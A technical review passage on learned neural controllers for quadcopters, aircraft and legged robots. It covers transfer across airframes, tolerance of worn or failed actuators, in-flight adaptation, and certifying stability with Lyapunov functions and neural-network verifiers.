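Recent controllers work on a far wider range of hardware. RAPTOR's single network, distilled from the 1,000 policies described earlier, flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a Crazyflie, it tracked a figure-eight with an error of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a network trained only for that drone. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues, 2024) reports real flights on drones whose masses differed by a factor of 3.7. Unlike the Delft network, both of these networks adapt in flight.

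Some of RAPTOR's drones also oscillated slowly up and down, a stability problem that its parameter ranges did not cover. An engineer who checked only mass, thrust and inertia would not have predicted it. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the motion in simulation, on drones with quite different parameters, by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They conclude that delays in the firmware and state estimation matter more for transfer than errors in the physical model.

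### What a successful transfer shows

A network that flies two different drones has stabilised two different control loops well enough for the task. The Delft general network flew drones whose pitch responses differed by a factor of 1.9, and whose thrust and motor speed also differed. This suggests that it has a substantial gain margin on at least one of them. Flying both drones is stronger evidence of robustness than flying one repeatedly, because repeated flights leave the plant almost unchanged.

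The stability margin remains unknown, because each drone is only one possible plant and the network could be close to instability on either. Success on both also does not prove that the network would fly a 4-inch drone with intermediate parameters, because the set of plants that one controller stabilises can have gaps when the plants have several states. Random sampling in training makes such gaps less likely but does not rule them out, and crash-free rollouts give only a statistical limit on their size.

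A general network can fail even on designs within its training ranges. Konstantaropoulos and colleagues tested theirs on six-rotor drones drawn from the same distribution as the training designs, after removing those that could not hover or turn fast enough. The network still crashed on 15% of them. Networks trained individually for each design flew 98%, so most of the failures came from the general network rather than from unflyable airframes. On a narrower set, with all the motors in one plane and pointing upwards, the general network succeeded every time. A new airframe within the wider ranges has roughly a one in seven chance of crashing, and its designer has to simulate it to find out whether it will.

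### What the designer has to redo

After a hardware change, the designer first has to measure the new parameters. The Delft group estimated theirs by linear regression on data from manual flights. If the new values, taken together, are within the training ranges, the existing weights may still work. The designer still has to recalculate the eigenvalues, delay margin and region of attraction for the new model, ideally before the modified drone flies, and then repeat the test flights.

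If the values are outside the ranges, the designer has to update the simulator and retrain. Training is now quick: *Learning to Fly in Seconds* reports a run of 18 seconds on a laptop, and Konstantaropoulos and colleagues need five minutes on a graphics card to train for a whole family of drones. But the new weights define a new policy, so none of the old margins or test results apply to it, and producing new ones takes far longer than training the network.

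Starting from old weights shortens the training further without changing this. Rehberg, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Transfer for Jump-Starting Control Policy Learning of Multirotors*, keep a library of trained policies and begin each new airframe from the most suitable one, which saved up to 73.5% of the simulated steps on average. They also tested ways to choose that policy. The difference in physical parameters between two airframes was a poor predictor of how much training a policy would save, with statistically insignificant correlations of 0.11 for four-rotor and 0.23 for six-rotor drones. Flying the old policy on the new airframe in simulation and recording its reward worked better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.55.

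Rehberg and colleagues also give up part of the end-to-end design to make hardware changes easier to handle. One network, trained by reinforcement learning, outputs the desired forces and torques. A second network, trained on exact solutions for the particular airframe, converts them into motor commands. After a change in motor layout, an engineer can check the second network separately against exact solutions. For three quadcopters, its largest error was below 0.01% of the thrust range when the motors' thrust limits were ignored, and 4.3% when they were included. The first network still needs retraining for the new airframe, and checking the second does not establish that the complete control loop is stable.

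## Injected faults and worn components

Machines also change in service as motors weaken, propellers chip, battery voltage sags and sensors drift. The network's weights stay the same, as they do after a deliberate hardware change, but in this case the engineer may not know that anything has changed and has no new parameters to put into the model.

### The threshold for a weak actuator

Take the scalar plant with the gain of 0.376, and let η be the actuator's effectiveness, the fraction of the commanded effect that it actually delivers. The plant becomes x(next) = 1.2x + ηu, and the loop multiplies the error at each step by

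1.2 − 0.376η.

The error shrinks to zero only if this factor is below 1, which requires η > 0.2/0.376, or about 0.53. The table also shows where the state settles under a steady push of 0.01 per step, such as a constant wind.

| η | Factor | Steps to halve an error | Offset under a steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.824 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.899 | 6.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.974 | 27 | 0.39 |
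| 0.55 | 0.993 | 102 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.012 | never (it doubles in 58) | grows without limit |

At 60% effectiveness the loop is still stable but takes more than seven times as long to recover as when new, so wear on this loop is visible before it becomes dangerous.

Other faults affect the same equation in different ways. A sagging battery lowers η for every motor. A stuck control surface sets η to 0 and adds a constant push. A sensor that reads too high by b doesn't change the factor but moves the resting point to about −2.1b. If the sensor fails completely, the feedback disappears and the factor returns to 1.2. Added delay doesn't change the lower limit on η, but it lowers the highest gain at which the loop stays stable.

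A damaged propeller on a quadcopter takes away some of the controller's authority and causes the three healthy propellers to tilt the drone. *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* compares a weakened motor to a payload hung beneath that motor. If the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded thrust, the controller must command 25% more thrust from it to hover level.

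The threshold exists because the plant is unstable without control. If the plant's own factor were 0.95 instead of 1.2, no loss of effectiveness could destabilise the loop. A business jet is mostly stable when nobody touches the controls and a quadcopter is not, so fault tolerance shown on one is weak evidence for fault tolerance on the other.

### Why a network has no single threshold

With a linear controller, one calculation gives the threshold for every state. If the plant has many state variables, the calculation uses the eigenvalues of a matrix instead of one factor, but the threshold still does not depend on the machine's current state.

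A network has no single gain. Its effective gain, −π(x)/x, changes with x. As long as the correction does not overshoot, the error shrinks from a given x only if

η × (−π(x)/x) > 0.2.

The network from the earlier examples has a gain of 0.376 for errors up to 1, and its output levels off beyond that. At x = 1.5 its effective gain is 0.25, so recovery from there requires η above 0.80. The region of attraction extends to 1.88 with a new actuator, but shrinks to 1.50 at 80% effectiveness and 1.13 at 60%. It still extends to about 1 just above the 53% threshold, then vanishes just below it.

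A network's response can also be weakest near the target. Suppose its gain is 0.25 for errors up to 0.1, and its output then rises with a slope of 0.4. At 70% effectiveness, small errors grow but larger ones shrink, so the state settles about 0.13 from the target, and counting crashes would not reveal the fault.

For a real quadcopter, the engineer has to repeat this check for many states and combinations of faults. Five levels of effectiveness for each of four motors make 625 combinations at every state. In practice, researchers mostly inject a few faults in simulation and observe the results.

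### A jet that lost most of its elevator

The most detailed of these tests used the simulated Cessna Citation on which Jansen measured handling qualities. In an earlier Delft master's thesis, subtitled *Hybrid Offline-Online Learning for Robust and Adaptive Fault-Tolerance*, Teirlinck (2022) trained two networks with soft actor-critic. One turns altitude errors into a target pitch angle, and the other moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The training described in the thesis included no aircraft faults.

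Teirlinck then compared this frozen controller with a version that keeps learning in flight. At each step, the learning version fits a local linear model to recent data,

Δx(next) = F·Δx + G·Δu,

where Δ means the change since the previous step. G measures how strongly the aircraft currently responds to its controls, so it plays the same role as η. The algorithm uses F and G to work out how to adjust the weights. It changes only extra layers that start out passing signals through unaltered, and it leaves the original layers frozen.

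Each fault began 30 seconds into the flight. The table gives the average tracking error in altitude, roll and sideslip, each as a percentage of its range.

| Fault | Frozen networks | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76% | 2.02% |
| Elevator 70% less effective | 7.99% | 2.53% |
| Ailerons 90% less effective | 3.28% | 2.46% |
| Ice on the wings | 4.67% | 1.92% |
| Part of the horizontal tail lost | 7.65% | 2.41% |

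Even the frozen networks kept the aircraft stable in every case, but with a weak elevator it strayed well off its altitude. Online learning removed most of that error but increased the oscillation in pitch. In a simpler simulation of pitch motion alone, Teirlinck also reversed the elevator, so that every command had the opposite effect. The frozen network failed, while the one that kept learning recovered. A reversed actuator corresponds to a negative η in the scalar example, where no fixed gain can stabilise an unstable plant for both signs of η.

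These figures come from one set of trained networks. The simulation also left out delays in sensing and in transmitting commands, which matter a good deal to a controller that infers the aircraft's response from successive samples.

Frozen networks on quadcopters have had less success with unfamiliar changes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control* (Deshpande, Minai and Kumar, 2021) trained one network normally and another against an adversary, a separate network that took over the motors 10% of the time and was trained to issue harmful commands. Both were then tested in simulation with between half and twice the original mass, while random errors corrupted up to half of the motor commands. For vertical motion, doubling the mass has the same effect as halving the strength of every motor. The adversarially trained network earned more reward, even with no disturbance, but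 its performance also fell as the changes grew.

### Adapting from recent history

Other researchers leave the weights fixed and give the network an estimate of the machine's current condition. The method, rapid motor adaptation, comes from legged robots. A Berkeley group used it for *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters*, in three steps:

1. In simulation, an encoder compresses 18 true properties of the drone, such as its mass, inertia and motor constants, into a list z of six numbers. The policy receives the state and z and outputs four motor speeds. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
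2. A separate adaptation network learns to reproduce z from the last 400 states and commands, which cover 0.8 seconds of flight. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator knows the correct z.
3. On the real drone, the encoder is no longer needed. The adaptation network supplies an estimate ẑ, and the policy acts on it.

In symbols, with k = 400,

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−k}, u_{t−k}, …, x_{t−1}, u_{t−1}), u_t = π(x_t, ẑ_t).

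The method works because a command and its result together give information about the plant. If a drone rises more slowly than expected for the thrust commanded, it is either heavier or weaker than assumed. The policy does not need to distinguish between the two if the remedy is the same, which may explain why estimating z worked better than estimating the physical properties. In simulated tests over a very wide range of drones, the method succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 38% for a version that estimated the properties directly and 18% for a policy with no estimate. Using the true z raised the success rate only slightly, to 69%.

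The same networks flew two real quadcopters, weighing 177 and 792 grams. Their arm lengths differed by a factor of 2.9 and their top motor speeds by a factor of four. A conventional outer loop set the policy's target thrust and rotation rates. The group added payloads of up to about 30% of the drone's mass in mid-flight, without giving the controller any information about them. In one test they hung weights totalling 290 grams from the larger drone. It sank each time, then returned to its position, adapting in around two seconds. In separate hover tests with a fixed payload, the average height error was 4 to 5 centimetres, compared with 19 and 40 centimetres for PID controllers tuned to each drone. *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* reports that the controller fails in aggressive flight.

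In a later paper, Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues extended their method to moving targets and to propellers whose thrust constants differed by a factor of more than 100. In simulation, the success rate stayed above 95% over most of the ranges they tried, but fell to 84% when the range of drones was 16 times as wide as in training.

### Faults inside and outside the training set

The two Berkeley papers also show that how well a controller handles a fault depends heavily on whether its training included that fault. The original controller had trained with payloads but never with a failing motor. When the group multiplied one motor's thrust by a random number between 0 and 1 for random periods, the controller succeeded in only 38% of trials, though this was still the best result among the methods they compared.

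They had expected some transfer, because a weak motor affects the drone much as a payload beneath that motor would. The heaviest training payload was half the drone's mass, placed at most 10% of the way along an arm in each direction. By a rough calculation, it tilts the drone in either direction about as hard as a motor that has lost a fifth of its hover thrust. Most of the random losses in the test were larger, which may explain why there was not more transfer.

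For their later controller, Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues included motor faults in training by scaling each motor's speed by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Thrust grows with the square of the speed, so a motor could lose up to 51% of its thrust. They then altered the firmware of both real drones so that one motor delivered 80% of the requested thrust. In three trials per drone, the learned controller took off and hovered. A conventional low-level controller with accurate parameters for the undamaged drone did so only on the small drone. The comparison slightly favors the network, because the conventional controller had no integral term, the usual remedy for a constant tilting force.

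Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, trained and tested a controller in simulation with one motor slowed by 10 to 20%, which removes 19 to 36% of that motor's thrust. Their network only adds a correction, capped at 20%, to a PID controller's command, so the system is not end-to-end. It succeeded in 95 of 100 hover tests, while the PID controller alone succeeded in 53. On a drone 50% heavier than the one used in training, the success rates were 91% and 55%. A test counted as a success if the drone stayed within 17 centimetres of its target for one second, so a flight that later diverged could also pass.

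*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports the largest recent test on weakened joints. Each joint has a health value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the policy's command as η does. A network called HealthNet estimates all the values from the last ten observations and commands, and passes the estimates to the policy. The paper compares this policy with one trained without faults and one trained on the same faults but given no estimates. All the results are from simulation and are averaged over three seeds and many combinations of weakened joints. The table gives average reward, except for the arm, where it gives the success rate.

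| Task | No faults in training | Faults in training | Faults in training, plus HealthNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, four legs, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, two legs, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Walker, planar model, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training on faults alone helped only modestly, and not at all with the cubes. Without information about which joint is weak, a policy has to compromise between the possible faults, as it does between drones when the drone is unidentified. A single overall health value also recovered only part of the benefit, because it doesn't indicate where to shift the effort.

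However, the Go2 and Cassie results may not apply to worn motors. The policy on those robots sets target joint angles, and the simulated fault scales the target's offset from a default pose. A joint with zero health therefore gets a constant target and can still hold it firmly, whereas a failed motor would let the leg fold.

After a severe fault, the original motion may no longer be possible. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes a four-legged robot that has lost both hind legs and has to drag its body. Convergence to the old trot is meaningless for this robot, so a stability claim has to be about the new motion. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with propeller failure in flight, notes that few studies address control after such a failure.

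Most of these experiments weaken actuators. Lost sensors, added delays and stuck surfaces have received far less attention, and Zhang, Wang and Zuo list delays, locked joints and combined sensor and actuator faults as future work.

### The estimator is part of the loop

Adaptation clearly widens the range of faults that a controller can tolerate. The dispute is about the second feedback loop it adds, in which the policy's commands affect the measurements, the measurements change the estimate, and the estimate changes the commands. This loop can become unstable even if the policy would be stable with a correct estimate.

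The scalar plant shows what the estimate has to achieve. Let the controller divide its gain by an estimate η̂ of the actuator's effectiveness. The factor becomes

1.2 − 0.376·η/η̂,

which is 0.824 whenever the estimate is right, however worn the actuator. If commands arrive two steps late, the loop is stable only for effective gains between 0.2 and 0.566, so η̂ has to stay between 66% and 188% of the true value. An estimator that mistook a healthy actuator for one at 60% would destabilise a loop that was fine without adaptation.

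The effectiveness estimate η̂ must also update quickly enough. Suppose the actuator suddenly drops to 40% effectiveness. The error then grows by 5% per step until η̂ reflects the drop. If commands cannot exceed 0.376, no controller can recover from an error above 0.75, so an error that starts at 0.3 leaves about 19 steps to estimate the new effectiveness.

The actuator's condition, η, is hardest to estimate accurately when the machine is near its target, because the controller then barely uses the actuator. The estimate from one step of data is η̂ = (x(next) − 1.2x)/u, so a control input u close to zero amplifies any measurement noise in the numerator. Averaging over a longer history reduces the noise but slows the response to a sudden fault.

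Two of the studies measured effects of this second loop. Teirlinck repeated the initial phase of online learning on an undamaged aircraft, with 50 runs for each of three spreads of random starting weights in the critic, the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward. All 50 runs converged without excessive control movement with the smallest spread, compared with 72% with the standard spread and 48% with the largest. The learned parameters became unstable in four of the 50 runs with the standard spread. The starting weights can therefore determine whether the adaptation works, though an engineer can choose the safer setting. Teirlinck also proposes resetting to the frozen networks if learning goes wrong.

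Kim and colleagues kept the controller the same and changed only the adaptation network. The drone settled with a transformer, which can weigh every part of the history against the rest. With a convolutional network of the kind used at Berkeley, it oscillated markedly in the example they plot, and the success rate fell from 95% to 86%. That drop is surprisingly small, given that the convolutional network's estimates were about 50 times less accurate. The PID controller and the learned correction probably provide much of the fault tolerance even when the estimate is poor.

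These results show that the estimator can affect stability, but they do not give a stability margin. To compute one, an engineer would have to treat the recorded history as part of the state, which adds 10,800 numbers (400 steps of 27) for the first Berkeley controller. Linearising such a loop at hover is possible, but proving anything about a whole region of states is much harder. Classical adaptive methods such as L1 control have guarantees, under assumptions that *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* calls possibly restrictive. In that paper's simulations, L1 control succeeded somewhat less often than the learned method. Under motor faults, the success rates were 33% and 38% respectively.

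### Wear that nobody sees

A further objection is that good compensation hides the signs of wear. In the table at the start of this section, a fixed controller recovers more slowly as the actuator wears, which a pilot or mechanic may notice. With perfect adaptation the factor stays at 0.824, so small errors die out as quickly as on a new machine. But adaptation cannot raise the actuator's limit. With commands capped at 0.376, the largest error from which the loop can recover is 1.88η, which falls from 1.88 on a new machine to 0.94 at half strength and 0.38 at a fifth. A worn machine can therefore respond normally to small disturbances and still fail to recover from a gust that a new one could handle.

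This does not make the fixed controller safer. At half strength it fails from every starting state except the target, while the adaptive one still recovers from errors up to 0.94. The danger is that people may keep flying a machine they would otherwise have grounded.

None of the fault studies described here measure this effect. They impose a fault of a given size and record the result, and Zhang, Wang and Zuo leave faults that change over time to future work. A test would have to reduce the effectiveness slowly over many flights and record the tracking error and the remaining region of attraction.

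The nearest evidence comes from the Citation with its networks frozen. When the ailerons lost 90% of their effect, the tracking error rose only from 2.76% to 3.28%, while the largest aileron deflection rose from about 4 degrees to 26. Ordinary feedback compensated for most of the fault without adaptation, so little of it showed in the flight path.

In the same figures, the fault showed clearly in the commands, which suggests monitoring them as a remedy. An adaptive controller can provide a more direct measure. HealthNet outputs a health value for every joint, which a maintenance system could log and compare with a limit. The six numbers in the Berkeley estimate also shift when the drone picks up a load, but they have no physical units, so someone would first have to determine which changes indicate wear. Both measures are learned estimates, and they are least reliable for actuators that the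 machine seldom uses.

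## Proofs with Lyapunov functions

For the scalar plant, one line of algebra gives the region of attraction at any level of wear. This is rarely possible with several states and a network in the loop. Eigenvalues and margins cover only small deviations, and flight tests cover only the starting states tried. A Lyapunov function can prove convergence from every starting state in a region.

### One inequality in place of every path

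Suppose a loop takes the state x to x′ in one step, and the target is x = 0. A Lyapunov function on a region D is a continuous function V that satisfies three conditions:

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 at every other state in D,

V(x′) < V(x) at every other state in D.

In continuous time, the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0, which means that the motion always points downhill on V.

We can prove convergence from these conditions without simulating any path. Let c be a level low enough that every state with V(x) ≤ c lies in D. A motion that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. V therefore keeps falling, and since it cannot go below zero, it approaches some limit. If that limit were above zero, the motion would stay forever in the closed ring of states where V lies between the limit and c. V drops by at least some fixed positive amount at each step in that ring,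 so it would eventually become negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and since V = 0 only at the target, the motion converges to the target.

The level c matters because a trajectory that starts near the edge of a box can leave it even if V falls at every state inside. The proof therefore covers only a level set that fits inside the box, and that set is usually smaller than the true region of attraction. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) simulated a magnetic levitation system and found that V fell over a wider area than any level set they could certify.

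A stable loop generally has a Lyapunov function. But the theorems that guarantee this rarely show how to construct one, as Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami point out in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026).

### A certificate for a two-neuron network

Take the plant x′ = 1.2x + u again, with the command u = −0.376x limited to ±0.1. This controller is exactly a small network with two ReLU units, where ReLU(y) is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise:

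u = −0.1 + ReLU(0.1 − 0.376x) − ReLU(−0.1 − 0.376x).

One candidate is V = x². For errors up to 0.266, the command stays within its limits and x′ = 0.824x, so V falls by about a third at each step. For larger positive errors, the command stays at its limit of −0.1 and x′ = 1.2x − 0.1, which is smaller than x exactly when x is below 0.5. Negative errors behave the same way. V therefore falls whenever |x| is below 0.5, and every such state converges. A state at exactly 0.5 stays there, and any state beyond it diverges, so in this case the certificate covers the entire region of attraction.

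If the actuator loses 30% of its strength, a command at the limit moves the state by only 0.07. V then falls only if 0.2|x| < 0.07, so the region shrinks to |x| < 0.35. The old certificate no longer holds, even though the network has not changed, because it included x = 0.4, from which the next state is 0.41 and the error keeps growing.

A designer who expects wear can prove the inequality in advance for every effectiveness between 70% and 100%. Because x′ depends linearly on the effectiveness, checking the two ends of the range is enough. The resulting certificate covers |x| < 0.35 and remains valid as the actuator wears within that range, but it excludes states with |x| between 0.35 and 0.5, from which a new machine would recover.

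If a disturbance of up to 0.01 in either direction acts at every step, V is certain to fall only for errors between 0.057 and 0.45. Every run that starts with an error below 0.45 then ends up within about 0.06 of the target.

### Training a policy and its certificate together

With one state, x² is an obvious guess for V. With several states, simple guesses often fail or certify only a small region, so researchers represent V by a second network and train it alongside the policy. Training uses a finite number of states, whereas the conditions must hold at all of them. The learner-verifier loop closes this gap:

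1. Start the policy from a controller that roughly works, and V from a shape that roughly suits it.
2. Sample states from the chosen region. Adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the average of max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + m), where m is a small margin. This penalty is zero if V falls by at least m at every sampled state.
3. Search for a state that violates the condition, by starting from random states and moving in the direction that increases V(x′) − V(x) fastest. Add any violating states to the data and return to step 2.
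4. When the search finds nothing, pass both networks to a verifier. If it returns a violating state, add that state to the data and return to step 2.
5. If the verifier proves that no violating state exists, compute the largest level set of V that fits inside the region. Every state in that set converges.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) describes a loop of this form. The search in step 3 takes little compute and removes most violations early. However, failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exist, so the loop still needs step 4.

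### How a verifier covers infinitely many states

A verifier has to prove an inequality at every point of a region, which it does by checking whole boxes of states at once. The crudest method passes intervals through the network. In the two-neuron example, the command is −0.1 for all x between 0.3 and 0.4, so x′ lies between 0.26 and 0.38. V(x′) is then at most 0.144 and V(x) at least 0.09, so this calculation cannot rule out a rise, even though V falls at every state in the interval. The bound is loose because it pairs the largest x′ with the smallest x, which never occur together. The verifier then halves the interval and repeats the calculation on each part, a procedure called branch and bound. Here it succeeds after cutting the interval into six pieces.

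Bound propagation usually needs fewer pieces because it carries straight-line functions of the input through the network instead of plain intervals. In the example, x′ − x = 0.2x − 0.1, which is at most −0.02 on the interval, so one piece is enough. If a network uses a curved function such as tanh, the lines can only enclose the curve, so some splitting is still needed. α,β-CROWN is a leading verifier of this kind, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on its use in control.

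Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that make a logical formula true. The designer enters the opposite of the desired claim, namely that the region contains a state, other than the target, at which V does not fall. If the solver proves that no values satisfy this formula, V falls everywhere in the region except at the target. The solver dReal, which many of these studies use, also works with intervals. Hu and colleagues explain that it keeps splitting boxes until each one either passes or becomes narrower than a set tolerance. If a box gets that narrow without passing, dReal reports a violation, even though V may fall throughout the box.

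For ReLU networks, a third option is mixed-integer programming, which gives each unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. The two-neuron network has three patterns of activity, and a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ. An optimiser searches the patterns and states together for the largest rise in V. *Hyperlyve* (2026) also relies on ReLU networks being made of flat pieces. It divides the Lyapunov function into these pieces and certifies them in parallel, using the plant's exact nonlinear equations.

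### Larger regions, with weaker checks in high dimensions

Earlier versions of the loop trained inside a fixed box, which limited the region they could certify. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, let the box grow. They use a theorem by Zubov about a function W that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. One such function is

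W(x) = tanh( a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt ),

where the integral follows the motion from x for all future time, and a and p are positive constants. If the motion converges quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If the motion never converges, the integral is infinite and W equals 1.

In the first stage, V learns to approximate W, which gives a running estimate of the region of attraction. The training data include states inside and outside the estimate, and the box expands to include the farthest points that converging motions reach. The second stage is a counterexample search like step 3 above. The table compares the certified or estimated volumes with those from the best of three earlier methods, averaged over successful runs.

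| System | States | Volume relative to best earlier method | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups, including pendulums and path tracking | 2 | 2 to 6 times | Formal proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 330 times | Formal proof |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 380 times | Search found no violation |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 150,000 times | Search found no violation |
| Ducted fan | 6 | No earlier result | Search found no violation |
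| Full quadrotor | 12 | No earlier result | Sampled motions all converged |

Li, Zhong and colleagues summarise the gain in volume as 5 to 150,000 times, although in three of the two-state set-ups the gain over the best earlier method was less than fivefold. Volume ratios grow quickly with dimension, so a factor of 150,000 in six dimensions corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each direction. That is still a large improvement, but the region has no formal proof of convergence. For the full quadrotor, more than a million sampled motions converged, yet longer searches still often found states where V rose.

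Li, Zhong and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives in the continuous-time condition, and verification was then 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. Each two-state set-up took about four seconds, compared with between two minutes and eleven hours for dReal. Verifying the cart-pole took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer for it. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved that motions cannot leave one particular level set, but not that they converge.

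### Networks designed for easier proofs

Another way to speed up the proof is to restrict the networks. Wei and colleagues use Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. This gives a limit on how sharply V can curve. The verifier computes V and its slope at the centre of a box and uses the curvature limit to bound V everywhere in the box. With the Lipschitz limit alone, a tenfold tighter tolerance can multiply the worst-case number of boxes by 10ⁿ for n states. With the curvature limit, the factor is 10^(n/2). For eight states, that is ten thousand instead of a hundred million.

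The table gives the time needed to prove that V falls, using the smallest network that Wei and colleagues tested for each system.

| System | States | dReal | Lipschitz method, on a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 16 minutes in two trials, over 1 hour in two | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 2 minutes in one trial, over 1 hour in three | 1.3 s |
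| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 hours | 8 minutes |
| Four-joint robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

These proofs cover smaller regions. On the cart-pole, the certified set fills 5.4% of a box that allows 0.9 metres of travel and 0.4 radians of tilt either way. The set's volume is about 0.5 in the model's units, compared with 306 for the cart-pole proof by Li, Zhong and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two cart-poles may have different parameters, but the smaller region probably explains part of the difference between 13 seconds and 21 hours.

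Unlike the other cart-pole proof, the Lipschitz proofs include disturbances, but only small ones. The planar quadrotor's certificate covers a side wind that accelerates it by up to 3 millimetres per second squared, and the robot arm's covers a vertical force of 0.025 newtons, roughly the weight of a small coin.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli restrict V instead so that it satisfies the first two Lyapunov conditions automatically. In their most successful design,

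V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network whose output always changes by at least half and at most twice as much as its input. V can then be zero only at the target, and the verifier has to check only that V falls. The policy itself is an ordinary network, so this differs from designs that keep the loop stable for any weights.

They tested six forms of V on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, both with two states, using five seeds for each combination. The verifier certified the training region within 15 minutes in 59 of the 60 runs. On the pendulum, the certified area averaged 132 with the design above, 60 with a plain quadratic V and 40 with an ordinary network. On the vehicle, though, the quadratic V did best once the verifier extended the proof beyond the training box, with an average area of 56 against 24. So a more flexible Lyapunov function does not always certify more states.

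### How training affects the proof

Both 2026 papers that start from a classical controller use the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). This is the optimal gain for the linearised plant with a quadratic cost, like the gain of 0.376 in the scalar example. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, because a random policy may make the loop unstable, and then no V can satisfy the conditions. They first train the policy to copy the LQR controller, then fit V to that policy, and then train the two together. Wei and colleagues also start both networks from LQR solutions, because random starts frequently fail for systems with many states. For a similar reason, Hu and colleagues first shape V into a quadratic bowl, but they do not start the policy from a linear controller.

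Starting from an LQR controller brings back only part of the hand design that end-to-end learning was supposed to remove, since computing an LQR gain takes a model and a few lines of code, and training then improves on it considerably. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the certified region on the cart-pole grew from 0.19% of the box with the LQR controller to 5.4% with the trained network. Li, Zhong and colleagues do without a linear start, but they need their first stage to produce a policy that almost works. When they skipped that stage and began with the counterexample search, every run failed on both systems they tested.

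Success also varies from run to run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, compared several methods on 150 pendulum cases and 90 path-following cases, which combined different physical parameters with ten seeds. Three earlier methods found an acceptable Lyapunov function in 12%, 55% and 69% of the pendulum cases, and in 44%, 0% and 29% of the path-following cases. Their proposed method reached 99% and 97% at its best settings, but its check samples a dense grid of states, so these successes are not formal proofs. The figures also combine the effects of the seed and the physical parameters, so they don't show how often a new seed alone would cause a failure.

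A failed attempt sends the designer back to training, and it does not show that the policy is unstable. The chosen V may simply be wrong for the loop. Consider a loop with two states:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂′ = 0.5x₂.

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every motion converges. But V = x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4.25 in the first step from the state (0, 1), so a verifier would correctly reject it. V = x₁² + 20x₂² falls at every state except the target, which proves that the same loop is stable.

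The same thing happened with trained networks when Li, Zhong and colleagues stopped after their first stage. On the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, all the runs passed the test with sampled motions, but none passed the search for violations. The policies apparently worked, even though V still rose at some states. A verifier can also fail to confirm a valid Lyapunov function because its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time.

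Most of these methods train the policy to make a proof possible. For a racing policy trained for speed, a designer would instead have to freeze the weights and search for a Lyapunov function V that proves the policy stable, as Long and colleagues did for policies from standard reinforcement learning. The certified networks are also small. The policy for the planar quadrotor in the Lipschitz study has one hidden layer of 32 units, while the Delft racing policies have three layers of 64.

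### The plant in the proof is a model

Every proof here is about a model of the plant, and sometimes only about an approximation of that model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov benchmark in which a small ReLU network replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but the proof then applies to the network rather than the equations. In their studies, Li and Zhong's group, Wei's group, Hu's group, Lu's group, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested their controllers only in simulation.

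One reply is to treat the model's error as a disturbance. If the difference between the model and the machine is at most ε(x) at every state, it is enough to prove that

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖·ε(x) < 0.

The second term is the largest increase in V that an error of this size could cause. Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound, and they leave finding that bound to others. For a drone, the bound would have to include motor lag, aerodynamic effects and wear over the whole region.

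Hu and colleagues assume that the designer can list every term that might appear in the model's equations, and they estimate the coefficients from measurements. With exact measurements, 50 samples were enough for the magnetic levitation system. If the measurements contain bounded errors, the method requires V to fall for every model consistent with the data. The designer doesn't need to know the coefficients in advance, but a missing term, such as airflow near a wall, would still invalidate the proof.

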